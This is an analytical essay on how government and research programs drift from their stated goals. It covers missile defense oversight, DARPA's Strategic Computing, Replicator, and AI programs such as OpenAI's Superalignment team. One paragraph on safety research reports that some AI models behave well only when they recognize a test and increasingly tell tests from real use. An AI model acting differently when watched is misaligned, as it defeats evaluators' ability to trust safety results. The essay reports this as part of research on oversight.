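Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, thought people might keep investing in a failing project to avoid admitting a mistake. In an experiment published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, he asked 240 business students to split research money between two divisions of an imaginary company. Some made the first investment themselves, and others inherited it from a previous manager. Staw then told them the chosen division had done well or badly and gave them another $20 million to split. On average, students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million, while the other groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

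This is known as *escalation of commitment*. It predicts that the people responsible for the original decision will be the most reluctant to stop, and that new leaders should find stopping easier. The long effort to repair the ground-based interceptors fits the first prediction, since the agency trying to fix them had also chosen and installed them.

The budget record goes against the second prediction. George W. Bush, who had no responsibility for SDI's failures, sharply raised missile defense spending after taking office in 2001. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 were not defending their own earlier budgets, since Democrats had controlled the House throughout SDI. SDI's own managers abandoned Starlab after spending $600 million on it. People determined to justify their past spending would presumably have kept it going.

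In later work with Jerry Ross, Staw argued that organizational and political pressures can keep a project going after personal motives have faded. This explanation fits missile defense better, but it is much harder to test because the pressure can come from contractors, voters and party leaders.

### Kurth: work for the next production line

The political scientist James Kurth focused on the contractors. In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), he observed that when a large aerospace production line was about to finish one weapon, the Pentagon tended to give it a contract for a similar one. The company wanted the work, local politicians wanted the jobs, and the Pentagon wanted the factory available for a future war. Kurth called this the *follow-on imperative*. It predicts that as old contracts run out, the same companies will get new ones for similar products.

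The change from Sentinel to Safeguard partly fits the idea that programs get funded to keep production lines open, since the Army kept the components and transferred the money. But no comparable production contract followed when Safeguard closed. SDI doesn't fit either, because it had no production line, spent its money on research and never deployed a weapon.

The argument that industry depended on a program worked against SDI in 1992. President Bush wanted to take back more than $3 billion for the Seawolf submarine, which shipyards needed for work. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted instead to keep building the submarine and to cut $1.3 billion from SDI, as Spring (1992) complained in *Confronting Byrd's Attacks on SDI*.

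Kurth's theory became more relevant once the agency began buying weapons in quantity. According to CSIS, research and development fell from 96.7 percent of the agency's budget in 2007 to 67.4 percent in 2014. Part of the drop was an accounting change, because Congress had stopped the agency from paying for production with research money. But purchases of American weapons also grew, reaching $1.41 billion in 2015. Many were for regional defenses that commanders overseas wanted, so the agency gained customers as well as suppliers.

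The replacement of the kill vehicle only partly fits Kurth's account. After canceling the Redesigned Kill Vehicle in 2019, the Pentagon planned to spend $4.8 billion over five years on a new interceptor, CSIS reported. The work continued, as Kurth would expect, but the contract eventually went to Lockheed Martin instead of Boeing and Raytheon, the main companies behind the canceled vehicle.

### What the voting studies found

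Studies have found only weak evidence that members of Congress with more defense work at home support missile defense more strongly, as we would expect if contractors had kept it alive. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* reviews earlier research and reports that senators from states with a large defense industry were slightly more likely to be hawks. The correlations were small, and party and ideology seemed to matter more. Tests in the House found little evidence that local defense spending changes votes.

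Two studies are directly about missile defense. In *Senate Voting On the Strategic Defense Initiative*, Pasley (2012) designed a statistical model of three Senate votes around the Gulf War. The model included party and ideology, which earlier studies had found significant, as well as how much each state might gain from SDI and whether the senator faced re-election in 1992. Pasley expected the apparent success of the Patriot missile to have won over Democrats, senators from states that stood to gain, and those seeking re-election.

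*In Defense of Homeland, Pork, or Ideology?* (Byers 2006), a bachelor's thesis, examined three Senate votes in June 2004 on proposals to constrain the program. Members of the Armed Services Committee were more likely to support missile defense. That may show the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors on the committee, but senators who already favor military spending also tend to seek seats on it. Byers found that only the first vote revealed much apart from partisanship, and warned that this method may not detect the influence of contracts well.

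These studies are limited evidence against the contractor explanation, because a company can influence which weapon the Pentagon buys without changing any Senate floor votes, and much of the bargaining over budgets takes place in committee. The studies do suggest that party and ideology are more likely to explain public support.

### FitzGerald: a symbol for a party

Frances FitzGerald, a journalist and historian, gave the fullest political account in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000). In her telling, SDI's appeal came from the promise that America could make itself safe from attack, which drew on old national beliefs, rather than from its hardware. Reagan was under pressure from a large movement to freeze nuclear weapons, and SDI let him offer voters something more hopeful than either the freeze or the threat of retaliation. Republicans later treated support for missile defense as a sign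 of loyalty to Reagan, and failed tests did little to change that.

On this view, funding should depend much more on which party is in power than on the threat or the test record, and supporters should care more about a commitment to defend the country than about any particular design. In 1991, for example, Spring advised Bush to present the issue to Congress as "For it or against it" and to veto any bill that split the program into parts.

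The budgets fit FitzGerald's account better than any rival account. Congress cut every SDI request from 1985 to 1993, when Democrats held the House throughout. After Republicans won both chambers, Congress appropriated $10.9 billion for 1996 to 1998, 31 percent more than Clinton had asked for. Funding jumped in 2002, after a Republican was elected president, and Barack Obama's first budget cut it by 13 percent. In 2025 Republicans passed the first large sum for Golden Dome without needing Democratic votes.

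Some evidence also suggests that public opinion can move defense budgets. In *Constituency Opinion* (1991), the political scientist Larry Bartels compared House members' votes on the 1982 defense budget with opinion in their districts. He estimated that public demand for more defense spending had added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the total. Those votes came before SDI, when public support for rearming was unusually high, so the effect on missile defense may have been smaller.

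But party symbolism explains the rises and falls in funding better than it explains the program's survival. Democrats controlled both houses from 1987 to 1994 and never ended the program. The Senate passed its version of the National Missile Defense Act in 1999 by 97 votes to 3. Obama's administration kept the ground-based system and later decided to enlarge it. Republicans may have had more reason to raise the budget, but Democrats also seem to have found some risk in voting for no defense at all. A smaller or more distant goal made it easier for them to keep funding the program without endorsing Reagan's promise.

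### Programs that narrowed and still ended

The explanations so far all start from an effort that survived. Several missile defense programs narrowed their goals and ended anyway, so narrowing alone is not enough to save a program.

The Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 with a chemical laser in its nose. The Air Force began it in the 1990s to shoot down short-range missiles soon after launch, and the Missile Defense Agency later wanted to use it against missiles of all ranges. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, canceled the second aircraft and reduced the first to a research project. In February 2010 it became the first airborne laser to destroy a ballistic missile in flight. The Pentagon still ended the project about two years later, after spending more than $5 billion.

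Gates had explained that a successful test would not be enough. The laser's range was so short that the aircraft would have had to circle inside Iran's borders to hit a missile launched from there. He told Congress that a useful version would need a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful.

The Kinetic Energy Interceptor was a fast rocket meant to reach missiles during the boost phase. Its managers later proposed using it in midcourse as well. In 2007 the agency narrowed the immediate work to developing the booster. The program's expected cost and schedule grew substantially, and the Pentagon canceled it in May 2009, before the booster had flown.

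SDI's managers had ended many of their own projects in much the same way. By mid-1993, they had canceled, replaced, transferred or downgraded Starlab, the large laser project, both kinds of orbiting interceptor, an interceptor for use inside the atmosphere and three sensor systems. According to GAO, these projects had cost about $6.1 billion, a fifth of everything spent on SDI. Some of the technology was useful elsewhere, so the money was not all wasted.

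One difference between the survivors and the rest is therefore their size. SDI and the agencies that followed it could give up a laser or an interceptor and still claim to be working on missile defense, while the Airborne Laser program could not continue without its laser. A large organization with several projects can treat the failure of one as a reason to spend more on another. These programs look much more durable when survival is judged by the whole organization than when it is judged by individual weapons.

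The ground-based system was harder to cancel than the two boost-phase weapons that Gates cut in 2009. It was the only American defense designed to protect the whole country from ICBMs, and the 1999 Act had made such a defense national policy. A president who canceled it would have had to tell the public that there was nothing to replace it, whereas Gates could still point to the interceptors in Alaska and California. Having weapons in the field also helped, though Safeguard had been shut down after it was deployed.

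It was also harder to show that the surviving programs had missed their goals. The Airborne Laser would have had to fly too close to its targets, which anyone could check on a map. Safeguard's goal was specific enough for Congress to see that the system no longer met it. The ground-based system could not be judged this way because officials had not said publicly how many missiles it had to stop. These few cases differ in many other ways, including cost and the president in office, but they suggest that a narrower goal protects a program mainly when the goal is also vague, or when ending the program would leave no other program to carry out an important mission.

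Interest in boost-phase defense returned after the 2009 cancellations. The Missile Defense Agency resumed developing lasers for it, then dropped that work in its 2021 budget request. CSIS judged that this effectively ended the agency's investment in boost-phase defense. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop space-based interceptors for the same task.

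## How auditors, testers and Congress detect a changed goal

Vague goals helped some missile defense programs survive, so it matters whether anyone checks a program's goal while the program is running. Pentagon review boards, auditors, weapons testers and Congress had some power to do this. But each compared the program with a different standard, such as a cost estimate or last year's plan, and could miss a changed goal if the program still met that standard.

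### Milestone reviews

The Pentagon takes a major weapon through a series of decisions called *milestones*. According to GAO, officials in the SDI era first decided whether a military need justified studying solutions. At Milestone I they chose which concepts to demonstrate, and later they decided whether to develop and produce the weapon. The Defense Acquisition Board, a panel of senior officials that included the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, advised on these decisions.

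SDI began as a research program, so it did not enter this process until Milestone I, in September 1987, after Reagan had approved the Phase I concept. The board raised technical, cost and management problems. Its staff and SDIO then took several months to agree on how to oversee the program. The Defense Science Board reviewed Phase I at the same time and found that the design was at an early stage. It wanted better answers on whether the system could survive an attack and pick out warheads, and it thought SDIO's management of the design was weak.

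These reviews changed the hardware and helped lower the estimated cost of Phase I. Missile defense officials told GAO that Brilliant Pebbles directly answered the acquisition board's concerns about the price and vulnerability of the carrier satellites. The board was still recommending design changes in June 1990.

GAO's account doesn't show either board asking whether a defense that let most of a first wave through was worth building. The acquisition board came closest when it asked SDIO to study other first steps, including limited protection. But President Bush changed the mission in January 1991, two months after SDIO had proposed another revision of the Phase I design. The board then organized its reviews around the new mission, understandably, since its members advised the Pentagon on how to buy weapons and had no authority to overrule a president on their purpose.

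### Baselines and yearly audits

Auditors can compare a program with its baseline. GAO has done this for the Missile Defense Agency almost every year, and the May 2023 audit was the twentieth, according to Breaking Defense.

Audits have been good at finding late deliveries and rising costs. The Missile Defense Agency completed only 65 to 70 percent of its planned deliveries and tests in fiscal year 2018, according to FAS's *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2023) found that the agency had again missed its goals in 2022. An earlier audit examined a design problem that emerged when a new ground-based interceptor was already in production, and which raised the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the interceptor worked from $236 million to about $1 billion, Defense Daily reported. Auditors also found that experts had repeatedly warned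 about the Redesigned Kill Vehicle before it was canceled, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*.

One weakness is that the agency sets its own yearly goals. If it plans ten deliveries one year and makes seven, it meets 70 percent of its goal. If it plans seven the next year and makes seven, it meets 100 percent without delivering more weapons. Auditors can detect the lower goal only if they also compare the new plan with the old one.

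Incomplete records make a changed goal harder to detect. Shephard Media's *GAO calls for MDA to change cost estimates* reports that the Missile Defense Agency's estimates did not cover the full life of its programs, and that the agency did not regularly update its flight-test estimates with actual costs. Congress therefore had limited information about what it was paying for. As of June 2022, the agency had not yet carried out 23 of GAO's earlier recommendations.

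GAO came closest to examining the purpose of missile defense in its 2024 audit of the Next Generation Interceptor. Pentagon officials had told the Missile Defense Agency to update the interceptor's threat-related performance requirements and to report changes in the threat, and GAO found that the agency had not fully done so. By April 2026, the interceptor's task included defending against Russia and China. Up-to-date requirements could have shown when they were added and how many of their missiles the interceptor had to stop.

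Golden Dome has had less scrutiny of this kind. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs but does not assess Golden Dome separately. GAO has examined a related program, the Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellites. According to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the Space Development Agency plans to order a new batch about every two years and replace each batch about five years after launch. *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver?*, also from GAO, adds that the Pentagon has no reliable cost estimates for the program. Because the satellites are continually replaced, there is no final product to judge, so auditors depend even more on a record of what each batch was supposed to do.

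### The Nunn-McCurdy law

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy law in the early 1980s to expose weapons whose costs were out of control. It applies to the cost of each weapon rather than to the total. The broader of its two measures is the *program acquisition unit cost*, which is essentially the cost of development and production divided by the number of weapons. The other leaves out development. The Pentagon must notify Congress if either measure rises above the baseline by these amounts:

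| Type of breach | Above the current baseline | Above the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

The second column is needed because the Pentagon can reset the current baseline. If a weapon's unit cost rises by 14 percent three times and managers reset the baseline after each increase, no single increase reaches 15 percent. But the unit cost has risen by 48 percent in all (1.14³ ≈ 1.48), well past the 30 percent limit in the second column.

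After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must cancel the program or certify, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do the job. The Sentinel ICBM, which is unrelated to the 1967 missile defense system of the same name, had such a breach in 2024. The Pentagon kept the program but withdrew its approval for full development and the associated baselines, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). A breach can therefore lead to a new baseline, and a reader who sees only the new one will miss the earlier cost growth.

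A program can breach the law even as its total cost falls. For example, an interceptor might cost $4 billion to develop and $60 million per unit to produce. Buying 100, as originally planned, would cost $10 billion in total, or $100 million each. The table shows what happens if the Pentagon buys fewer.

| Interceptors bought | Total cost | Unit cost | Change in unit cost | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
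| 100 | $10.0 billion | $100 million | – | None |
| 80 | $8.8 billion | $110 million | +10% | None |
| 70 | $8.2 billion | $117 million | +17% | Significant |
| 60 | $7.6 billion | $127 million | +27% | Critical |
| 50 | $7.0 billion | $140 million | +40% | Critical |

Halving the order saves $3 billion but causes a critical breach, because spreading the same development cost over fewer interceptors raises the cost of each one. The law would therefore alert Congress to one kind of narrowing, a decision to build a much smaller defense.

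The law's unit-cost test would not detect a cut in required performance. Suppose the Pentagon still buys 100 interceptors but accepts that each will hit its target 40 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. The unit cost stays the same, so there is no breach. If the lower standard also lets engineers use a cheaper sensor, and production falls to $45 million each, the unit cost drops from $100 million to $85 million and the program seems to be saving money. But if each interceptor targets a different warhead, the cost per warhead destroyed, for which the law sets no threshold, rises by 70 percent, from $125 million ($10 billion / 80) to $212.5 million ($8.5 billion / 40).

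The law has mattered less in missile defense than in most other weapons programs. It depends on the baseline a program normally receives when it enters full development, and the 2002 exemptions let the Missile Defense Agency field weapons without that step.

### Operational testing and the 2025 cuts

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York gun failed tests, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). In missile defense, the testers found technical weaknesses that cost auditors would have missed, but they could not test the ground-based system against a required number of missiles because none had been set. Even when a written requirement exists, testers judge a weapon by the current version, so a weapon can pass because officials have lowered the requirement.

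On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The official reason, given in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, out of a budget that CBS News put at roughly $377 million.

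The office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office closed two directorates, one of which covered space and missile defense, but it also set up a new space unit.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts did not cause all of this drop, because some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programs to watch, including some outside their expertise, and that they had lost access to test data for about two months. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though GAO did not identify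 any that already had.

*Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, by Bertrand, reports that the testers had put Golden Dome on their oversight list about a month before Hegseth's order. A letter released by Senator Warren's office in October 2025 cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. Hegseth was also changing how the Pentagon buys weapons in general, and said in November that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Warren and another Democrat said that the programs dropped from the oversight list included some that "could enable the Golden Dome architecture" (Breaking Defense, *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs*, 2025).

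Other weapons may also escape full testing, as missile defense could after 2002. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster route that skips some usual steps. Its staff worried that the armed services might use this route to avoid tests required by law.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, but the watchdog group POGO has put copies online. The decision had to do with concern about exposing the military's vulnerabilities, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a reason to keep some test results secret, but the law already lets the office classify a report if it also gives Congress an unclassified version. Old reports are especially useful for detecting a changed goal because a reader can compare what the testers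 said about the same system ten years apart.

### Bans on a named weapon

Congress can also forbid the Pentagon to deploy a particular weapon. In 1991 it barred Brilliant Pebbles from the first stage of a national defense, and kept restrictions on orbiting interceptors the next year. Enforcing such a ban only requires checking whether the weapon is part of the deployment, which can be done without a cost estimate or test.

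A ban is useful when officials keep a weapon but change the reason for it. Bush had redirected SDI toward limited strikes, but Dick Cheney still told Congress that weapons in space were important for threatening Soviet missiles that carried several warheads, which he called a "key objective of U.S. arms reduction policy". With a ban, Congress could keep the interceptors on the ground without deciding which purpose was the real one.

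A ban on one weapon leaves officials free to change the goal of everything else. It does not require anyone to assess whether the weapon suits its new purpose, so it could block a sensible change as easily as a bad one. The 1991 ban also left open how much research on the weapon should continue.

In 1985, Congress set legal conditions for deploying SDI that dealt more directly with performance, but how strict they were depended on how officials defined survivability and cost-effectiveness.

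### Who notices a change of purpose

| Form of oversight | Change in cost | Change in performance | Change of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition board reviews | Yes | Yes, in the proposed design | Only indirectly, by asking for alternatives |
| Yearly audits | Yes, if estimates are complete | Partly, through missed tests and deliveries | Rarely |
| Nunn-McCurdy law | Yes, for unit cost | No | Only in the review after a critical breach |
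| Operational testing | No | Yes, best with a written requirement | No |
| Ban on a named weapon | No | No | Only if the new purpose needs that weapon |

Comparing official statements from different years has been the most reliable way to detect a change of purpose in missile defense. GAO's auditors did this in 1993 because Senator John Glenn had asked them to trace how SDI evolved. They concluded that the program's mission was to deter a massive Soviet attack until 1990, and to stop limited attacks from 1991.

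Even that comparison missed the much lower standard set for Phase I, because the auditors treated 1983 to 1990 as a single mission. Bill Davis noticed the lower standard because his four-part description recorded the required effectiveness as well as the threat.

Members of Congress can ask what a program is for, but they may not get a full answer. At the April 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Deb Fischer asked what threats Golden Dome was being designed to defend against. Marc Berkowitz answered with types of weapon, such as ballistic and hypersonic missiles, but did not say how many the system had to stop. Without that number, senators cannot tell whether a later version of the program has a smaller goal.

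In January, congressional appropriators complained that they lacked the budget information to oversee Golden Dome. They required a spending plan and a system architecture, according to MeriTalk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget* reports that they also wanted performance metrics. If those metrics include the size of the attack Golden Dome is meant to stop, they would give Congress a baseline for detecting a change in the program's goal.

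### The managers' reply

Program managers object that a fixed baseline penalizes programs for acting on what they learn. If engineers discover during a test that a different sensor works better, for example, switching to it may make them miss a delivery goal for the year that they would have met with the worse one. General Ronald Kadish argued in 2002 that the Missile Defense Agency should not have to reopen its baseline for every new threat. Lieutenant General Heath Collins told the April 2026 hearing that the agency had "evolved" its system since 2004 to deal with new threats, use new technology and follow national policy.

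GAO sees some benefit in flexibility. Shephard Media's *Missile defence acquisition process needs more tweaking, says GAO* reports that GAO credited the Missile Defense Agency's flexible approach with getting weapons into the field quickly. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO blamed "overly prescriptive requirements" for some delays across the Pentagon and recommended developing weapons in repeated cycles. It also criticized programs that kept the same delivery date while earlier steps slipped, because an unchanged date can be misleading.

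GAO's preferred method still has a minimum. Developers begin with a *minimum viable product*, an initial set of capabilities that they improve in later versions. Managers can change the design as they learn without lowering that minimum.

If the minimum requirement has to change, managers can keep the old figure next to the new one, with the date and the reason. The team would then have to state whether, for example, it had tested a better sensor or had halved the required interception rate because it could not reach the original one.

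## AI research programs that changed their goals

In October 1983, seven months after Reagan's speech on missile defense, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published a plan for computers that could see, understand speech and reason. The agency, which had also begun Project Defender, called the program Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the program in ten years and never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. By 1993 the agency was instead pursuing faster computers for large scientific calculations.

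### The three machines DARPA promised

The program's two founders disagreed about what it was for. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, wanted to pay for research on chips, computer designs and AI software, and thought nobody could predict which uses would follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to sell the program to Congress and insisted on three military machines, each with a timetable. The published plan combined the two ideas. Its overall goal was "a broad base of machine intelligence technology", and the three machines ranked just below it.

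| Machine | Promise in 1983 | Best result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Averaged 14 km/h on a test road in November 1987 | DARPA canceled it in April 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | Help a pilot with navigation, aircraft systems, tactics and mission planning | A strong demonstration in March 1988 | Nobody had put it into operational use by 2000 |
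| Battle management, for the Navy | Assess both sides' forces, simulate options and draft an operations plan | Did in 90 minutes a readiness review that took staff 15 hours | The Pacific Fleet used it routinely |

The vehicle attracted the most attention and had the hardest task. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what computers of the day could manage. Low autumn sunlight glittering on pebbles in the road surface also confused the vehicle, as did dirt that trucks had tracked onto the pavement. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, found that it needed different road-following programs for flat ground, hills and curves.

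The vehicle had to meet specific goals in public demonstrations on fixed dates. Martin Marietta's engineers could not risk failing in public, so they chose safe methods that would get them through the next demonstration, such as assuming that the road was perfectly flat. They had little time to try the riskier software that DARPA was paying universities to write. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the project "too much demo-driven" during a review in November 1987. DARPA then dropped the milestones, and ended the project five months later. The Army had also shown little interest in it. Fixed requirements, which the ground-based missile defense lacked, can therefore hold back research when researchers do not yet know how to meet them.

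DARPA changed the goal of the Pilot's Associate when the project was going well. A contractor team led by Lockheed gave a successful demonstration in 1988. Soon afterward, DARPA was under political pressure to show usable products and told the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver something for an existing aircraft. The engineers fell back on conservative technology. Officials called the final demonstration in June 1992 an "unqualified success", but Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

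The battle manager probably did best because it had the narrowest task and a user who wanted it. It kept track of which ships were ready for which assignments. At Pearl Harbor, the software received the same data as the fleet's staff, and naval officers tested each version and asked for changes. Still, DARPA had planned five expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases) for the Pearl Harbor headquarters alone, and the Navy ended up with two useful ones.

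### From machine intelligence to a trillion operations a second

DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose expert system that could support all three machines, but only systems custom-built for one job worked well. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, compared the pursuit of AI to rowing to the moon. By 1989 he had cut the office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million. SDI had also absorbed Strategic Computing's research on a new type of chip. When a deficit law forced spending cuts in 1986, Reagan protected SDI, so the cuts fell more heavily on programs such as Strategic Computing.

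Meanwhile, the program's work on parallel computers was going well. Stephen Squires was funding machines that divided a job among many processors, and he wanted one that could perform a trillion operations a second by 1996. In 1989 he drafted a second plan for Strategic Computing, which listed machine intelligence as one item under software. DARPA never released the plan. The agency published no annual report on the program after 1988, and its director, Craig Fields, did not mention the program by name in the March 1990 budget testimony.

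A government-wide high-performance computing effort, which became law in December 1991, gave Squires's machines a new purpose. They would work on "grand challenges", large scientific problems that Roland and Shiman describe as "collected to fit the solution that Squires had already invented". The purpose came after the equipment, as it had with Safeguard.

DARPA's shift to faster computers was goal drift, because Cooper had sold Congress a plan for machine intelligence and DARPA never told Congress that it had given up on it. The shift still led to worthwhile research, and there was a good case for the new goal. Scientists wanted faster computers for reasons unrelated to DARPA's difficulties, and anyone could measure whether a machine had reached a trillion operations a second, which computer makers eventually achieved. Kahn could also say that a technology base was all he had ever wanted,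 and the work on speech recognition met or exceeded its 1983 targets.

DARPA was also reluctant to have the program's history written. It commissioned one from Roland and Shiman, then withdrew the money before they finished. The official responsible reasoned that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to the records, although they did not think anyone was hiding a scandal. They concluded that Congress should require a review after any research project of this size.

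### Replicator's uncounted drones

The Pentagon set a much simpler target in August 2023. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Replicator program would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) recall that staff chose this wording after checking which suitable systems the Pentagon was already funding. The program would cost about $1 billion over two years. In September 2024 the Pentagon added a second task, defending bases against small drones.

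Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defense official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by then. DefenseScoop (2025) also reported a total below the goal, and could not get officials to discuss the program's status, cost or progress. Hicks had said in January 2025, just before leaving office, that the program was on track. Hicks and Sherman cite a former official who left in June 2025 and said that hundreds of systems had reached the troops and thousands more were on contract. They write that they "cannot say for sure" whether the program met its target by August.

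Some of Replicator's problems were with hardware. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favors military restraint, summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that some systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and that others existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could direct large numbers of different drones in an attack, which was the part of Replicator that depended most on AI.

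The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) in November that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. A month later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that the group was working on larger, one-way attack drones and that a separate program, Drone Dominance, would handle the small ones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The group's director told senators in March that it was using reconciliation money to "prove out a new way of warfare" (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026), a much looser goal than a set number of drones.

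Puresource News, a small news site, reports that the White House requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before, and that nearly all of it would come through reconciliation. If that is right, the money faces the same obstacle in Congress as Golden Dome's funding.

It is not yet clear whether Replicator adapted its goal or drifted from it. Missing a deadline does not by itself change a goal, and Michael announced the move to larger drones publicly. There was also a good reason for the move, since the Congressional Research Service had questioned whether Replicator's drones could fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific. But the Pentagon has not said publicly whether it ever fielded the thousands of drones it planned, and some members of Congress have complained that information about the program was hard to get. If the Pentagon did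 field them, the later change looks like adaptation, but if it stopped counting because the number was embarrassing, the change was drift.

### Rising goals for AI capability

Missile defense officials have often changed a goal after failing to reach it, while the leading AI developers have more often set a harder capability goal after reaching one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes systems that had reached the gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also describes AI agents that could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

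Progress since then has been faster on at least one demanding measure. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent in November 2026. Agents still fail on most projects, but the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Kahn's bet that much faster computers would help produce machine intelligence looks better now than it did in 1993.

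This is the main difference from missile defense, and the cost of testing helps explain it. A developer can run a new model on a benchmark thousands of times, and customers soon find out whether it does useful work. Intercept tests are expensive and rare, and they cannot show how good an enemy's decoys are. When progress is easy to see, a company has little need to lower its goal and can benefit greatly from raising it.

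Safety research is more like missile defense because its goals can shrink without any visible failure. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can get the same score as a safe model, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Researchers must also prepare for systems that do not exist yet, as missile defenders prepare for attacks that have not happened.

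### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of *alignment* for AI systems much smarter than humans. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. OpenAI assigned the work to a new team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist (OpenAI, 2023, *Introducing Superalignment*). The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years.

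OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and acquired another 900 by 2027, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2 percent of the total.

The team published its best-known result that December in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023). People will one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves, but nobody can test this yet, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They had a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, label the answers to a set of language tasks, then trained the stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability. This was encouraging,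 though the researchers did not regard it as a solution.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team within days, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for computing power and never supplied the promised 20 percent.

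OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, took over alignment research but left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. Closing one team did not by itself mean that OpenAI had abandoned the goal, since the original announcement said many teams would contribute and the company has continued to publish alignment research.

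The pledge's stated purpose did change, however. In 2023 it was the alignment of superintelligent systems. In the summer of 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pledge as a commitment of at least 20 percent of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This made it easier to meet, because safety efforts can also include keeping today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice. Altman presented the broader purpose as what the company had said all along, much as SDI officials had done with Phase I.

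Based on these facts, the change was drift. Reorganizing the research does not explain why a pledge about superintelligence became one about safety in general, though the reorganization may have been sensible. OpenAI also did not say whether the 2027 deadline still applied when it closed the team. The company has been more definite about capability. In October 2025, Altman set March 2028 as the target date for a fully automated AI researcher.

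### Google DeepMind's more modest interpretability

Many interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have hoped to reverse-engineer a model completely. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that their team had turned away from this aim. They would start from specific safety problems, use whatever method worked, and measure their progress on test tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a secret that researchers have trained it to keep.

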